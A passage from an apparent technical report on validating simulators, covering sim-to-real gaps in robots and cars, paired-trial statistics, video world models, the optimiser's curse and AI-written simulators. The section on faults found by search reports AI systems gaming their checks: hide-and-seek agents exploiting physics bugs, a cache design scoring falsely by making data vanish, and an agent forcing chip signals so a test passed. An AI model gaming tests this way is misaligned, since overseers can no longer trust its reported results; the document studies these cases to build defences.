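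In the simulation, that gap shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened on three. The reason is that the secret questions weighted skills slightly differently from the public ones. A score in this model is a weighted sum of skills, so the change in score is

$$\Delta s = \sum_i c_i\,(w_i^{\text{secret}} - w_i^{\text{public}}),$$

where $c_i$ is the company's level in skill $i$ and $w_i$ that skill's weight. For a clinical benchmark, the public weight on knowledge is 0.65. Suppose that the rest is on reasoning, that a company has 0.5 in knowledge and 0.7 in reasoning, and that the secret questions weight the two equally. The score then rises from 0.57 to 0.60, although the system is no better for doctors.

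The researchers tested this explanation by changing one part of the simulation at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules plan instead of language models | Same direction on 12 of 13 benchmarks |
| Secret questions keep the public weights | Each benchmark's gap widens in 40–70% of runs, with no stable pattern |
| Final skills rescored under both sets of weights | Correct direction on all 13 |
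| Starting skills rescored in the same way | Wrong direction on three |
| Different set of benchmarks at the start | Clinical and legal benchmarks no longer widen in the rule-based runs |

The first row makes it unlikely that quirks of a language model caused the result, although both versions share the same scoring rules. The second suggests that the changed weights, rather than secrecy itself, caused it. The fourth shows that the simulation was necessary, because the pattern appeared only after companies had spent months improving the skills the benchmarks rewarded. Together, these checks are good evidence about how the simulated market works.

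These results are not evidence that any real benchmark behaves this way, because the researchers chose the skills, the benchmark weights and the formula for customer satisfaction. When they measured satisfaction only among safety-minded customers, four of the 13 results changed direction. In a small comparison, the results for how concentrated the market becomes were also opposite depending on whether rules or language models did the planning. Dave and colleagues write that the simulation "predicts no real market" and offer it as a source of hypotheses. An evaluator considering secret questions could use it this way by first measuring whether the secret and public questions reward the same skills.

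## Measuring the gap between simulation and reality with paired trials

A robot can attempt the same task many times, so engineers can run its control program once in a simulator and once on the real machine, under matching conditions, and compare the results. The control program, which roboticists call a policy, uses camera images and other sensor readings to choose the robot's next movement. The difference between a policy's performance in simulation and in the real world is called the sim-to-real gap.

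For robots that handle objects, much of the gap comes from contact. Whether a cup stays in a gripper depends on friction, the softness of the fingertips and differences of a few millimetres in position. A simulator with slightly wrong values can show a firm grip where the real cup would slip. Sensors also contribute, because a simulated robot is often given its exact position, while a real one has to estimate it. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) found that a real wheeled robot's position estimate was off by about 40 cm, which a laser scanner reduced to 7 cm. Real motors also carry out the same command slightly differently each time.

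Delays and other people matter more for cars. A car moving at 15 m/s travels 1.5 m in a tenth of a second, so a simulator that leaves out a 0.1-second braking delay makes the car stop 1.5 m too early. Pedestrians and other drivers are harder to simulate. If the simulator replays them from a recording, they repeat their recorded movements even when the simulated car does something that would have made them stop or swerve.

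Small errors can grow because a policy reacts to the result of its last movement. If the gripper ends up 5 mm too far left, the camera image changes, which can lead to a different next movement and a missed cup.

### Why randomising the simulator doesn't measure the gap

Developers who train a policy in simulation often vary friction, weights, lighting and delays at random from run to run, which they call domain randomisation. The policy has to learn movements that work across the whole range of values. If real conditions fall within that range, the policy may well work there too. Developers have trained walking robots and robot hands this way.

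Good simulated results across the range are only weak evidence that the gap is small, however. Suppose a policy picks up a cup in 95% of 1,000 simulated runs, with the friction coefficient varying between 0.4 and 0.8. The standard error is only 0.7 percentage points, but the 95% applies to the range the developer chose. If the real cup is wet and its friction coefficient is 0.2, or if it bends in a way the simulator can't represent, the policy may drop it every time. The developer needs real-world measurements to find out whether the range was wide enough.

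### The same trial in both worlds

Kadian and colleagues carried out an early test of this kind. They scanned a laboratory room with cardboard obstacles and loaded the scan into Habitat, a simulator for indoor robot navigation. They ran nine navigation policies on the same routes in the real room and the simulated one, for a total of 810 runs. The half in the real room took 40.5 hours.

The researchers first used nearly the same settings as a public 2019 competition held in Habitat. Almost every policy succeeded nearly every time in simulation, while success in the real room varied widely. The correlation between the two success rates was 0.18. One cause was that simulated robots slid along walls they hit, while the real robot stopped, and some policies had learned to exploit the sliding. After the researchers switched off sliding and tried different amounts of motor noise, the correlation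 rose to 0.844. On a score that also rewards short routes, the number of policy pairs ranked differently in simulation and reality fell from nine to five out of 36.

The correlation of 0.844 is a calibrated value, because the researchers chose the settings that maximized it for these nine policies in this room. Testing those settings on new policies or in a second room would have been fairer. The best setting had no motor noise, even though real motors are noisy. The researchers suspect that their noise model was wrong, so adding a feature meant to make a simulator more realistic can make its predictions worse.

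The correlation they used, Pearson's $r$, measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, added a measure of ranking, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 when the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise, then

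$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j|\, v_{ij}.$$

Suppose three policies have real success rates of 90%, 50% and 45%. A simulator that swaps the last two in its ranking gets an MMRV of $(0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3 \approx 0.03$, and one that swaps the first two gets $(0.40 + 0.40 + 0)/3 \approx 0.27$. An ordinary rank correlation would be the same for both simulators, but the second would lead a developer to choose the 50% policy instead of the 90% one.

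Li and colleagues used both measures to test SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot setups. They adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until it moved like the real one, and pasted photographs of the real scene behind the simulated objects. For six policies on one of the robots, the average correlation was 0.924 and the MMRV was 0.056. When they instead averaged results over many randomised versions of the scene, the correlation fell to 0.778 and the MMRV rose to 0.143. Appearance strongly affected some policies. Octo-Base, for example, never succeeded with the simulator's original arm colours, but succeeded in 29.3% of runs with colours copied from the real arm.

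As with the reservoir's release plans, an error shared by all the policies does not change their order, so neither measure detects it. If the simulator overstated every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points, the correlation would still be a perfect 1 and the MMRV a perfect 0. Correlations over a few policies are also very uncertain. With five policies and a correlation of 0.8, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.99.

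### Newer policies and other simulators

A simulator that is accurate for one set of policies may not be accurate for another. *AutoEval* (2025) compared SIMPLER with real robots again and found that the simulator's accuracy depended on the policy. For example, Open-π0 did very badly in simulation at putting an eggplant into a sink, but often succeeded on the real robot.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) describes a larger test of five recent vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which follow written instructions, using three simulators and nine tabletop tasks. The researchers changed the scene in four ways and made 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. The table gives the correlation between simulated and real success.

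| Simulator | Changed lighting or image | Changed layout | Reworded instruction | Unfamiliar object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.09 | not tested | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| REALM | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

SIMPLER's average is far below the 0.924 that its developers reported, although the robot and tasks were also different. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five policies matched the real one perfectly when the wording changed, but was unrelated to it when the lighting or image changed. A single correlation for the whole simulator would hide this difference and could mislead someone who wants to know how a robot will cope with evening light.

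The real results are also uncertain. The researchers ran each policy five times on each task under each kind of change, or about 45 times per kind of change across nine tasks. With that many runs, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so some of the apparent ranking errors may be due to chance in the real trials.

Easy tasks probably account for some of the very high correlations reported between simulated and real results. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 with 752 real trials of picking up objects, but greater uncertainty for opening and closing things, which had fewer real trials. *X2Real* (2026) followed one policy across different tasks and found a correlation of 0.96 for general manipulation but 0.74 for all tasks together. The policy succeeded at putting a spoon in a bowl both in simulation and in reality, but in different ways.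 Agreement on the result is weaker evidence in such a case, because the simulated movement might fail on the real robot.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Paired trials can also correct a simulator's average. Suppose a policy attempts a task 100 times on the real robot and 100 times in simulation, with matching conditions for each pair.

| | Simulated success | Simulated failure | Total |
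|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 67 | 3 | 70 |
| Real failure | 13 | 17 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The simulator is too optimistic by 10 percentage points on these pairs. Now suppose that it also makes 5,000 cheap runs and succeeds in 82% of them. One can estimate the real success rate by taking the average of all the simulated runs and adding the average difference between real and simulated results in the pairs:

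$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i) = 0.82 + \frac{3 - 13}{100} = 0.72.$$

Here $y$ is a real result and $f$ a simulated one, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. The differences are +1 in three pairs, −1 in 13 and 0 in the rest, so their variance is $0.16 - 0.10^2 = 0.15$. The standard error of the estimate is

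$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{5000} + \frac{0.15}{100}} \approx 0.039.$$

The 100 real trials alone give 70% with a standard error of 0.046. Reducing the standard error to 0.039 without a simulator would take nearly 40 more real trials. The 5,000 simulated runs alone give 82% with a standard error of only 0.005, but that estimate is probably about 10 points too high.

Running more simulations would barely reduce the uncertainty, because nearly all of what remains comes from the 100 pairs. The simulator is useful here only because its result tends to agree with the real one in each pair (the correlation is 0.60). If the success rates stayed the same but the results were uncorrelated, the variance of the differences would be $0.21 + 0.16 = 0.37$ and the standard error 0.061, and the engineers would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator.

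The estimate is correct on average, even with a bad simulator, as long as the simulated runs use a random sample of the conditions in which people want to use the robot and the real trials use a random subset of that sample. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the method by drawing all the test conditions first and then randomly picking which ones the real robot will face.

Engineers can easily break this rule by testing where it is convenient. Suppose half of the robot's work will be on wet floors, where the simulator overestimates the success rate by 30 percentage points, and half on dry floors, where it overestimates it by 10. If all the real trials are on dry floors, the correction is 10 points when it should be 20. The estimate is then 72% although the real success rate is 62%, and running more simulations will not reveal the mistake.

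In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tried this method, which they call SureSim, on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Each test used 60 paired trials and many more simulated runs, up to 700 for one policy and over 2,100 for the other. The saving is the share of real trials engineers could skip and still get an equally narrow confidence interval.

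| Policy and starting positions | Correlation in the pairs | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one task, five positions | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General policy π0, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General policy π0, the three easier positions | −0.05 | none |

The last two rows differ only in whether the hardest starting position was included. The simulator apparently predicted that this position was hard, but not which objects the robot would drop at the other three positions. A good correlation can therefore come from a single obvious difference between conditions.

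The study also followed its own sampling rule only approximately. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so the researchers ran the extra simulations with models from a different collection, filtered to resemble the real objects. They acknowledge this, but the guarantee behind the confidence intervals depends on the two collections being alike.

A related method, control variates, gives the simulated results less weight when they are only loosely related to the real ones. In the example of 100 pairs, the best weight is about 0.69, which gives an estimate of 71.4% with a standard error of 0.037. *Sim2Val* (2025) applied control variates to an automated car, using 138 pairs of real and simulated intersection crossings and 781 further simulated ones. For the closest distance to another vehicle, an equally narrow interval would have required 807 real crossings without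 the simulator. The reduction in real trials was much larger than in the robot study because the correlation was 0.995. The simulator reconstructed recorded drives, and a minimum distance is easier to reproduce than whether a cup slips. Badithela and colleagues warn that, with few real trials, control-variate intervals can miss the true value more often than they should.

Whichever method engineers use, the result is an average for one policy. A retrained policy needs new pairs because the simulator's error may differ. An average of 72% is also not the probability that a particular action will succeed. The table of pairs is more useful for judging that. The simulator showed success in 13 of the 30 attempts that failed in reality, so its false-pass rate is 43%, with a standard error of 9 points.

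### Video models that stand in for the world

Building a simulated kitchen by hand takes a long time, so developers have begun to use video models as learned simulators, which researchers call world models. A world model takes an image of the scene and the policy's next movements, and generates the images that the robot's cameras would show. The policy reacts to these images, and the model generates the next ones. At the end, a person or another AI judges from the video whether the robot succeeded.

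Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) adapted the company's video generator, Veo 2, to a two-armed robot in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks. In familiar scenes, the predicted ranking of the eight versions largely matched the real one, but the predicted success rates were too low. For one version, they also changed the scene in four ways, such as adding a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up. The video model ranked these changes well by how much they hurt performance (MMRV 0.06), and predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86. But this is a very small sample, and four unrelated pairs of numbers would reach 0.86 about one time in 14.

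The team also used the model to look for dangerous behaviour. In one generated video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. Both happened again when the team rebuilt the scenes with props. Using an imperfect simulator this way is sensible because a real trial can confirm each danger it finds. But the researchers do not report how many dangers the model missed, so a video without an accident is not evidence that the action is safe. The episodes also lasted only eight seconds, people judged the videos, and objects sometimes appeared in them out of nowhere.

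False successes are a particular concern when a simulator screens actions. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes video models that showed completed tasks after the gripper had missed the object. The paper reports reducing the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, but measured against a conventional simulator instead of a real robot. The model that judges the videos can also be wrong. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a language model gave high ratings to some videos in which the scene had hardly changed.

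Realistic video is a poor guide to accuracy. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven video models with real robot runs and found that staying faithful to the robot's actions over a long run mattered more than realistic images. The comparison used 324,000 simulated "rollouts", but these are short segments. A full attempt takes 20 to 30 of them, so the comparison covers roughly 11,000 to 16,000 attempts.

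*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest correlation among these studies, 0.983, for six policies and 540 real runs. But its video model received each policy's complete sequence of actions, apparently recorded on the real robot. Such a recording contains hints about what happened, such as a second reach after a dropped object, and no recording exists for an action that hasn't been carried out. *ProWorld* (2026) let the policy react to the generated images, which is closer to checking a proposed action, and reports a correlation of 0.95 for three policies on four tasks.

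A simulator can predict a policy's success rate accurately and still get the reasons for its failures wrong. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven video models on whether they reproduced how, when and under which conditions a policy fails. On one set of tasks, the models' rates of planning errors and clumsy movements were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. The researchers also looked for small changes, such as moving a basket, that sharply reduced a policy's success in a conventional simulator. The video models understated the drop in 95.2% of these comparisons. For example, if moving the basket cuts success from 80% to 20%, a video model might show a fall from 75% to 60%. Someone using that model to set limits for the robot would then set them too wide.

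Car companies use similar models. Waymo (2026) announced one that is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates camera images and readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. Waymo's engineers can use it to simulate a tornado or an elephant on the road, or to replay a recorded drive with the car behaving differently. The company describes the results as highly realistic and says they stay consistent even when the new route departs far from the recorded one. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) also attributes the claims about the model's benefits to the company. The announcement includes no error rates or comparison with real drives, so these remain Waymo's claims.

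Waymo could test part of this with data from its nearly 200 million miles of driverless travel. Engineers would start the model from a recorded scene, give it the car's actual movements and compare the generated lidar distances with the measured ones. Replays in which the car behaves differently are harder to check, because no recording shows how the other drivers would have reacted. Engineers could stage some of those encounters on a closed track with hired drivers. For the tornado, they could at most check parts of the simulation, such as how rain and flying debris affect the sensors.

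## What happens when an AI searches the simulator for its best action

Paired trials measure a simulator's error for the policies and conditions that engineers sampled. But an AI may run thousands of candidate actions through the simulator and submit the one with the best result. That action usually ranks first partly because it is better and partly because the simulator overstates its benefit. The simulator's error therefore tends to be larger for the chosen action than for ordinary actions, and more skewed toward overstating the benefit.

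### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general. Suppose the AI operator compares 100 release schedules that would all lead to the same peak. The simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, so it is unbiased for any single schedule. But the AI picks the schedule with the lowest predicted peak. The lowest of 100 predictions lies about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, so the chosen schedule looks about 0.75 m safer than it is. If the true peak is 100.1 m for every schedule, the AI will typically submit one with a simulated peak of about 99.35 m, and water will go over the dam.

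The overstatement is 0.46 m with 10 schedules and 0.97 m with 1,000. It grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of schedules.

Real schedules differ in quality, which weakens the effect. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the paper gives figures for three options. If all three are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the average shortfall is still 0.54, although the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in its simulation model.

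The Bayesian remedy is to move each simulated peak towards the average of all the schedules:

$$\text{corrected peak} = \text{average} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(\text{simulated peak} - \text{average}).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the simulator's errors and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true peaks. If both are 0.3 m, the factor is one half. The best of 100 schedules then looks about 1.06 m better than average but is actually about 0.53 m better, so the search is still worthwhile. This correction needs no extra simulations, but it requires knowing $\sigma$ and $\tau$, and the errors have to be roughly normal.

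A rare, large fault breaks that last condition. A bug that makes the peak 3 m too low for one schedule in 200 would add only 1.5 cm to the average error, and a test on 50 randomly chosen schedules would miss it 78% of the time. But a search over 1,000 random schedules has a 99% chance of including an affected one, and the AI will then submit that schedule because no other looks nearly as good. A search that builds on its earlier successes may find the bug much sooner.

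### Four attempts at each harmful plan

In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, the simulator passed 891 of the 900 safe ones and 20 of the 100 harmful ones. Now let the AI rework any proposal that fails and try again. If each new version of a harmful plan has an independent 20% chance of passing, four attempts get 59% of the harmful plans through. Say that search raises the number of harmful passes from 20 to 60, while the number of safe passes stays the same:

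$$\frac{60}{891 + 60} \approx 6.3\%.$$

Before the search, 2.2% of passed proposals were harmful. The simulator's code is unchanged, so repeating the old validation on the original proposals will again give a false-pass rate of 20%. To get the rate that applies to this AI, the tester has to let it search and then use a method other than the simulator to determine which of its passed proposals are harmful.

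### Errors that build up over many steps

A release schedule is a single choice, but an AI may also control the gates hour by hour, following a policy that responds to the lake. A result from 2002 by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, known as the simulation lemma, limits how wrong a simulator can be about such a policy. The policy earns a reward between 0 and $R_{\max}$ each hour, for example 1 while the lake is safe. Its value is the expected sum of these rewards, with a reward $t$ hours ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count less. Then

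$$|V_{\text{real}} - V_{\text{sim}}| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_p\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

In this formula, $\varepsilon_r$ is the simulator's largest error in the reward for any one step, and $\varepsilon_p$ is the largest share of probability it assigns to the wrong next states in any one step.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the policy's horizon is about 100 hours, and with $R_{\max} = 1$, the highest possible value is 100. If the simulator misplaces a thousandth of the probability in each step ($\varepsilon_p = 0.001$), the second term is 9.9, or about 10% of that maximum. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the horizon is about ten hours and the second term is 0.09, which is less than 1% of the maximum of 10.

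Long horizons are hard because a wrong step leaves the simulated lake in a wrong state for all the hours that follow, and more errors can occur in any of those hours. This is why the term contains $(1-\gamma)^2$. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this accumulation of errors as the reason some developers run learned simulators for fewer than ten steps at a time.

The bound is often pessimistic. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it counts misplaced probability again at every step, so the total can exceed 100%. Their corrected bound is 9.0 instead of 9.9 in the example above, and 49.7 instead of 99 if $\varepsilon_p$ is 0.01. They also construct a case that reaches the corrected bound, so no general bound can be lower. In that case, the real system earns 1 in every step, while the simulator has a small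 chance in each step of entering a state that earns nothing from then on. For most real systems, a simulator's errors are less permanent. If a simulated lake is a little too high, for example, more water flows out through the gates and part of the error disappears.

The lemma compares the same policy in the simulator and in reality, but the AI chooses the policy that does best in the simulator. Lobel and Parr show that this policy can do worse in reality than the policy that is best there by up to twice the bound, here 18 out of 100, because the simulator may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the chosen one.

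In practice, the bigger difficulty is knowing $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$. They are worst-case errors over every state and action, whereas validation usually measures average error over recorded states. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, note that a learned simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at a single crucial step, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. Someone who puts the average error into the formula gets a number that looks cautious but isn't a bound.

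### Faults that search has found

Researchers who evolve programs or simulated creatures have known for decades that search finds bugs. They mostly shared examples informally until *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 such stories from 90 submissions. One of its four categories covers cases where evolution revealed and exploited unknown faults.

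A sequel, *AI Finds A Way* by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), adds 26 cases from newer kinds of AI. In one, two teams learned to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo simulator. The seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it over the hiders' walls, because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders learned to press a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach.

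Learned simulators have the same weakness. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game *Doom*, then trained a player entirely inside the imitation. In early experiments, the player found a way of moving that kept the monsters from ever firing, even when a fireball had begun to form. This does not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber warned that such a policy will fail there, usually because it visits states far from the training data, where the imitation is wrong.

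These anecdotes show that exploitation happens in many kinds of simulator, but not how often. Both collections chose cases because they were surprising, so they leave out searches that went as planned.

### AI-designed chips and stents

Recent work on engineering design gives better evidence because it includes the size of the false gain. In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a program-writing system from Google DeepMind, to design rules for a processor's cache. The cache is a small, fast memory, and the rules determine which data to discard when it is full. A simulator called ChampSim scored each design. An early design, Policy12, appeared to beat the best previous rule by 3% in one setting and 4% in another.

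Policy12 sent some written data past the cache, which ChampSim doesn't support. The data vanished from the simulation, so the processor never spent time storing them in main memory. ChampSim contains a check against this, but compiling the program for speed removes it, and a search that needs thousands of runs needs the fast version. The policies that Gupta and colleagues later reported as genuine improvements gained 0.7% and 0.9% in the same two settings. Policy12's false gain was more than four times as large, so a search that ranks designs by score will always rank Policy12 above them. A balance check like the one for the reservoir's water, confirming that every write ends up in the cache or in main memory, should catch this fault.

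Agents also interfere with tests more directly. *DUET* (2025) describes an agent that was meant to reproduce a hardware fault by feeding a chip design suitable inputs. Until its developers gave it stricter instructions, it forced the design's internal signals so that the fault appeared automatically.

In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra redesigned a magnesium stent, a tube of zigzag struts that holds a blood vessel open, to reduce the strain in its bends. The search used a simulator that takes two hours per design, and there one of the agent's designs had about 25% less strain than the original. When the researchers ran that design in a fuller simulator that the agent had never seen, the improvement was 14%.

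Chance explains little of the missing 11 points. When the researchers rebuilt nearly identical designs, the scores differed by less than 2% of the original score, far less than the gain. Most of the shortfall probably comes from what the faster simulator leaves out, especially the crimping of the stent onto its balloon before use. The fuller simulator also assumed a different alloy. Simulating the crimping revealed side effects that the search could not have taken into account. The new design needed about 16% more force to crimp, and neighbouring bends touched. A later design scored 32% better in the fast simulator, but the researchers ran the fuller check on the earlier one.

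A conventional search can also drift into conditions for which the simulator has no data, as happened when an industrial optimiser called Tosca worked on the same stent. Tosca achieved a 39% reduction in the stress it was told to reduce, but strain in patches it was not allowed to reshape rose to about 2.7 times the highest value for which the simulator had material data. Above that value the simulator assumes constant stress, so an optimiser that monitors stress cannot detect further increases in strain.

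### What the defences cost

The table uses the reservoir example to show how much some common defences help. The AI again chooses among 100 equally good schedules, and every simulator has errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. Each entry is the average amount by which the chosen schedule still looks safer than it really is. The columns differ in how strongly the simulators' errors for the same schedule are correlated.

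| | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 0.75 m | 0.75 m | 0.75 m |
| Average of 5 simulators | 0.34 m | 0.58 m | 0.75 m |
| Average of 20 simulators | 0.17 m | 0.55 m | 0.75 m |
| One simulator for the search, another to check the winner | 0 m | 0.38 m | 0.75 m |

An ensemble of 20 simulators needs 2,000 runs for this search. The ensemble works well if the simulators' errors are independent, but they rarely are. Neural networks trained on the same records end up with the same gaps, and hydrological models from different teams may all leave out the ponds upstream. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from 5 simulators to 20 hardly helps.

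Developers often penalise actions on which an ensemble of simulators disagrees. Suppose the AI looks for the schedule with the lowest score, where the score is the average simulated peak plus twice the spread between simulators. A schedule with an average peak of 98.9 m and a spread of 0.5 m scores 99.9 m, so it ranks below one with a peak of 99.1 m and a spread of 0.1 m, which scores 99.3 m. The penalty keeps the search near familiar actions, so it also rejects unusual actions that are right. Before a storm larger than any on record, every adequate release may be unusual. The penalty also misses any fault that all the simulators share, because such a fault produces no disagreement, and the search will favour actions for which the spread understates the simulators' error.

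Limiting the number of candidates is easy but helps little with ordinary errors. Going from 1,000 schedules to 100 reduces the overstatement only from 0.97 m to 0.75 m. It helps more with the rare bug, lowering the chance that the search includes an affected schedule from 99% to 39%. Limiting the search to actions like those already tried in reality is more useful, because it protects even against faults common to all simulators, as long as the real trials would have revealed them. However, the search then misses any better actions outside that range. Short simulated runs also limit the build-up of errors, but a ten-hour run can't show the peak of a storm that arrives in three days.

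The rules of the search can also close loopholes in advance. Starostina and colleagues limited the stent's shortening in millimetres rather than as a percentage, because lengthening the stent lowers the percentage without making the stent better. Two of three early answers from the language model had lengthened it. The team also fixed the scoring before the run and counted any design that crashed the simulator as a failure. Such rules take little effort, but they close only the loopholes that somebody has thought of.

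Dann and colleagues propose repairing the simulator instead. They treat its training as a game against an adversary that looks for the policy $\pi$ whose value the simulator gets most wrong:

$$\min_{\text{simulator}}\; \max_{\pi}\; |V_\pi(\text{real}) - V_\pi(\text{simulator})|.$$

In experiments on control tasks, this method reduced prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that matter for choosing a policy. It can expose faults that every simulator shares, because it compares the simulator's predictions with reality. But it needs real data from the situations where the simulator is most wrong. Collecting that data is acceptable with a small robot but not with a full dam.

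A second simulator that isn't used in the search seems to give the most benefit per extra run of any option in the table. It needs one extra run, and at a correlation of 0.5 it beats the ensemble of 20. Its prediction is still uncertain by almost 0.3 m, but it is less biased towards the winner. Building and validating it takes work, though, and it can be slow to run. The fuller stent simulator took 17 hours for the original design and 39 for the agent's.

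A second simulator with the same error rates but independent faults would pass 894 of the 951 proposals that passed the first, 12 (1.3%) of them harmful. If it had exactly the same faults, it would pass all 951. The second simulator also loses its value if the AI can keep trying. If each version of a harmful plan independently has a 20% chance of passing, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten passes. Engineers should therefore use the second simulator on very few finalists and not feed its scores back to the search. Gupta and colleagues scored designs on short runs and repeated the promising ones on runs ten times as long, which exposed some designs that did well only on short runs. But a longer run in the same simulator would still lose Policy12's data.

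Of these checks, only a real trial of the finalist doesn't depend on a simulator, and it is usually the slowest and most dangerous. It also has to stay outside the search, because a search can exploit a physical test just as it can exploit a simulator. Dharna and colleagues retell a case in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to wire a physical circuit meant to produce a steady 25 kHz signal. One circuit scored almost perfectly. When the researchers examined it with an oscilloscope, a different instrument from the one used for scoring, they found that it was a radio receiver. It was amplifying signals from nearby computers that happened to look steady for the two milliseconds of each measurement.

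Testing several finalists and keeping the best reintroduces a small optimiser's curse. With ten equally good finalists and a measurement error of 0.1 m, the winner looks about 0.15 m better than it is. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares statistical corrections for real experiments of this kind and finds that the best one depends on how similar the options are. A simple alternative is to test the winner once more and use only the new result. At the reservoir, a full trial would need the storm itself, so the owner can test only parts of the chosen schedule, such as by checking on a dry day whether the gates can follow its sequence of openings.

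## Simulators written by AI: their errors and the tests that find them

The AI that searches for the best release schedule may also have written the simulator it uses for the search. Nobody has used such a simulator before. Its most troublesome faults are silent errors, in which the program runs normally but gives a plausible wrong answer.

### From a description to a running program

Most AI-written simulators in recent studies are discrete-event models, in which the state changes only at separate moments, such as when a part reaches a machine or a clerk finishes a file. The AI starts from a written description, records of past operation, or both. In the simplest systems, a general coding agent reads the description, writes the whole program and runs it on an example. Other systems divide the work into stages.

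DEVS-Gen, described in *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), plans a simulator before writing any code. In the paper's warehouse example, a language model first lists the components, such as robots, chargers and the order queue, and fixes which messages each one can send and receive. It then writes each component separately. Before writing the code that connects them, the model gets a summary of the finished components, because their details may no longer match the plan. DEVS-Gen never runs the program during this process.

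The researchers tested the generated programs on seven scenarios by checking each program's event log against rules taken from the description, such as that no effect may come before its cause. They did not compare the code with a model solution, since one description allows many correct programs. They scored separately whether a program ran and produced a readable log, and whether the log obeyed the rules. With a small Llama 4 model writing the code, DEVS-Gen scored 1.0 for running and 0.31 for behaviour, so a weak model can evidently write programs that run but often break the rules. With GPT-5.2, the scores were 0.90 and 0.87.

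*G-Sim* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2025) adds a calibration step. A language model proposes the simulator's structure, and a separate search fits its parameters to data. The system then summarises the remaining errors in words, for example that the simulator overestimates the number of intensive-care patients at weekends. The language model uses this summary to revise the structure, and the cycle repeats.

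For a hospital with a limited number of beds, the best version of G-Sim had an error of 5.2 on a measure of distance between distributions, while a neural network trained on the same data had an error of 199. With the other calibration method tested, G-Sim's error was 101, about the same as the 102 for the language model's first draft, which had no calibration.

G-Sim also predicted the course of an epidemic under a lockdown, although its data contained no lockdowns. But the "real" hospital and epidemic in these tests were simulators that the researchers had written. In both the researchers' epidemic and G-Sim's version, a lockdown multiplies the infection rate by a factor, so the test did not check whether G-Sim can predict how people respond to a lockdown. The epidemic was also a variant of the SIR model, which was very probably in the language model's training data. Proposing the right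 structure for a system that no textbook describes is harder. Holt and colleagues add that G-Sim's uncertainty ranges assume the proposed structure is correct. If the structure is wrong, the ranges can mislead, as with the reservoir model that left out the ponds.

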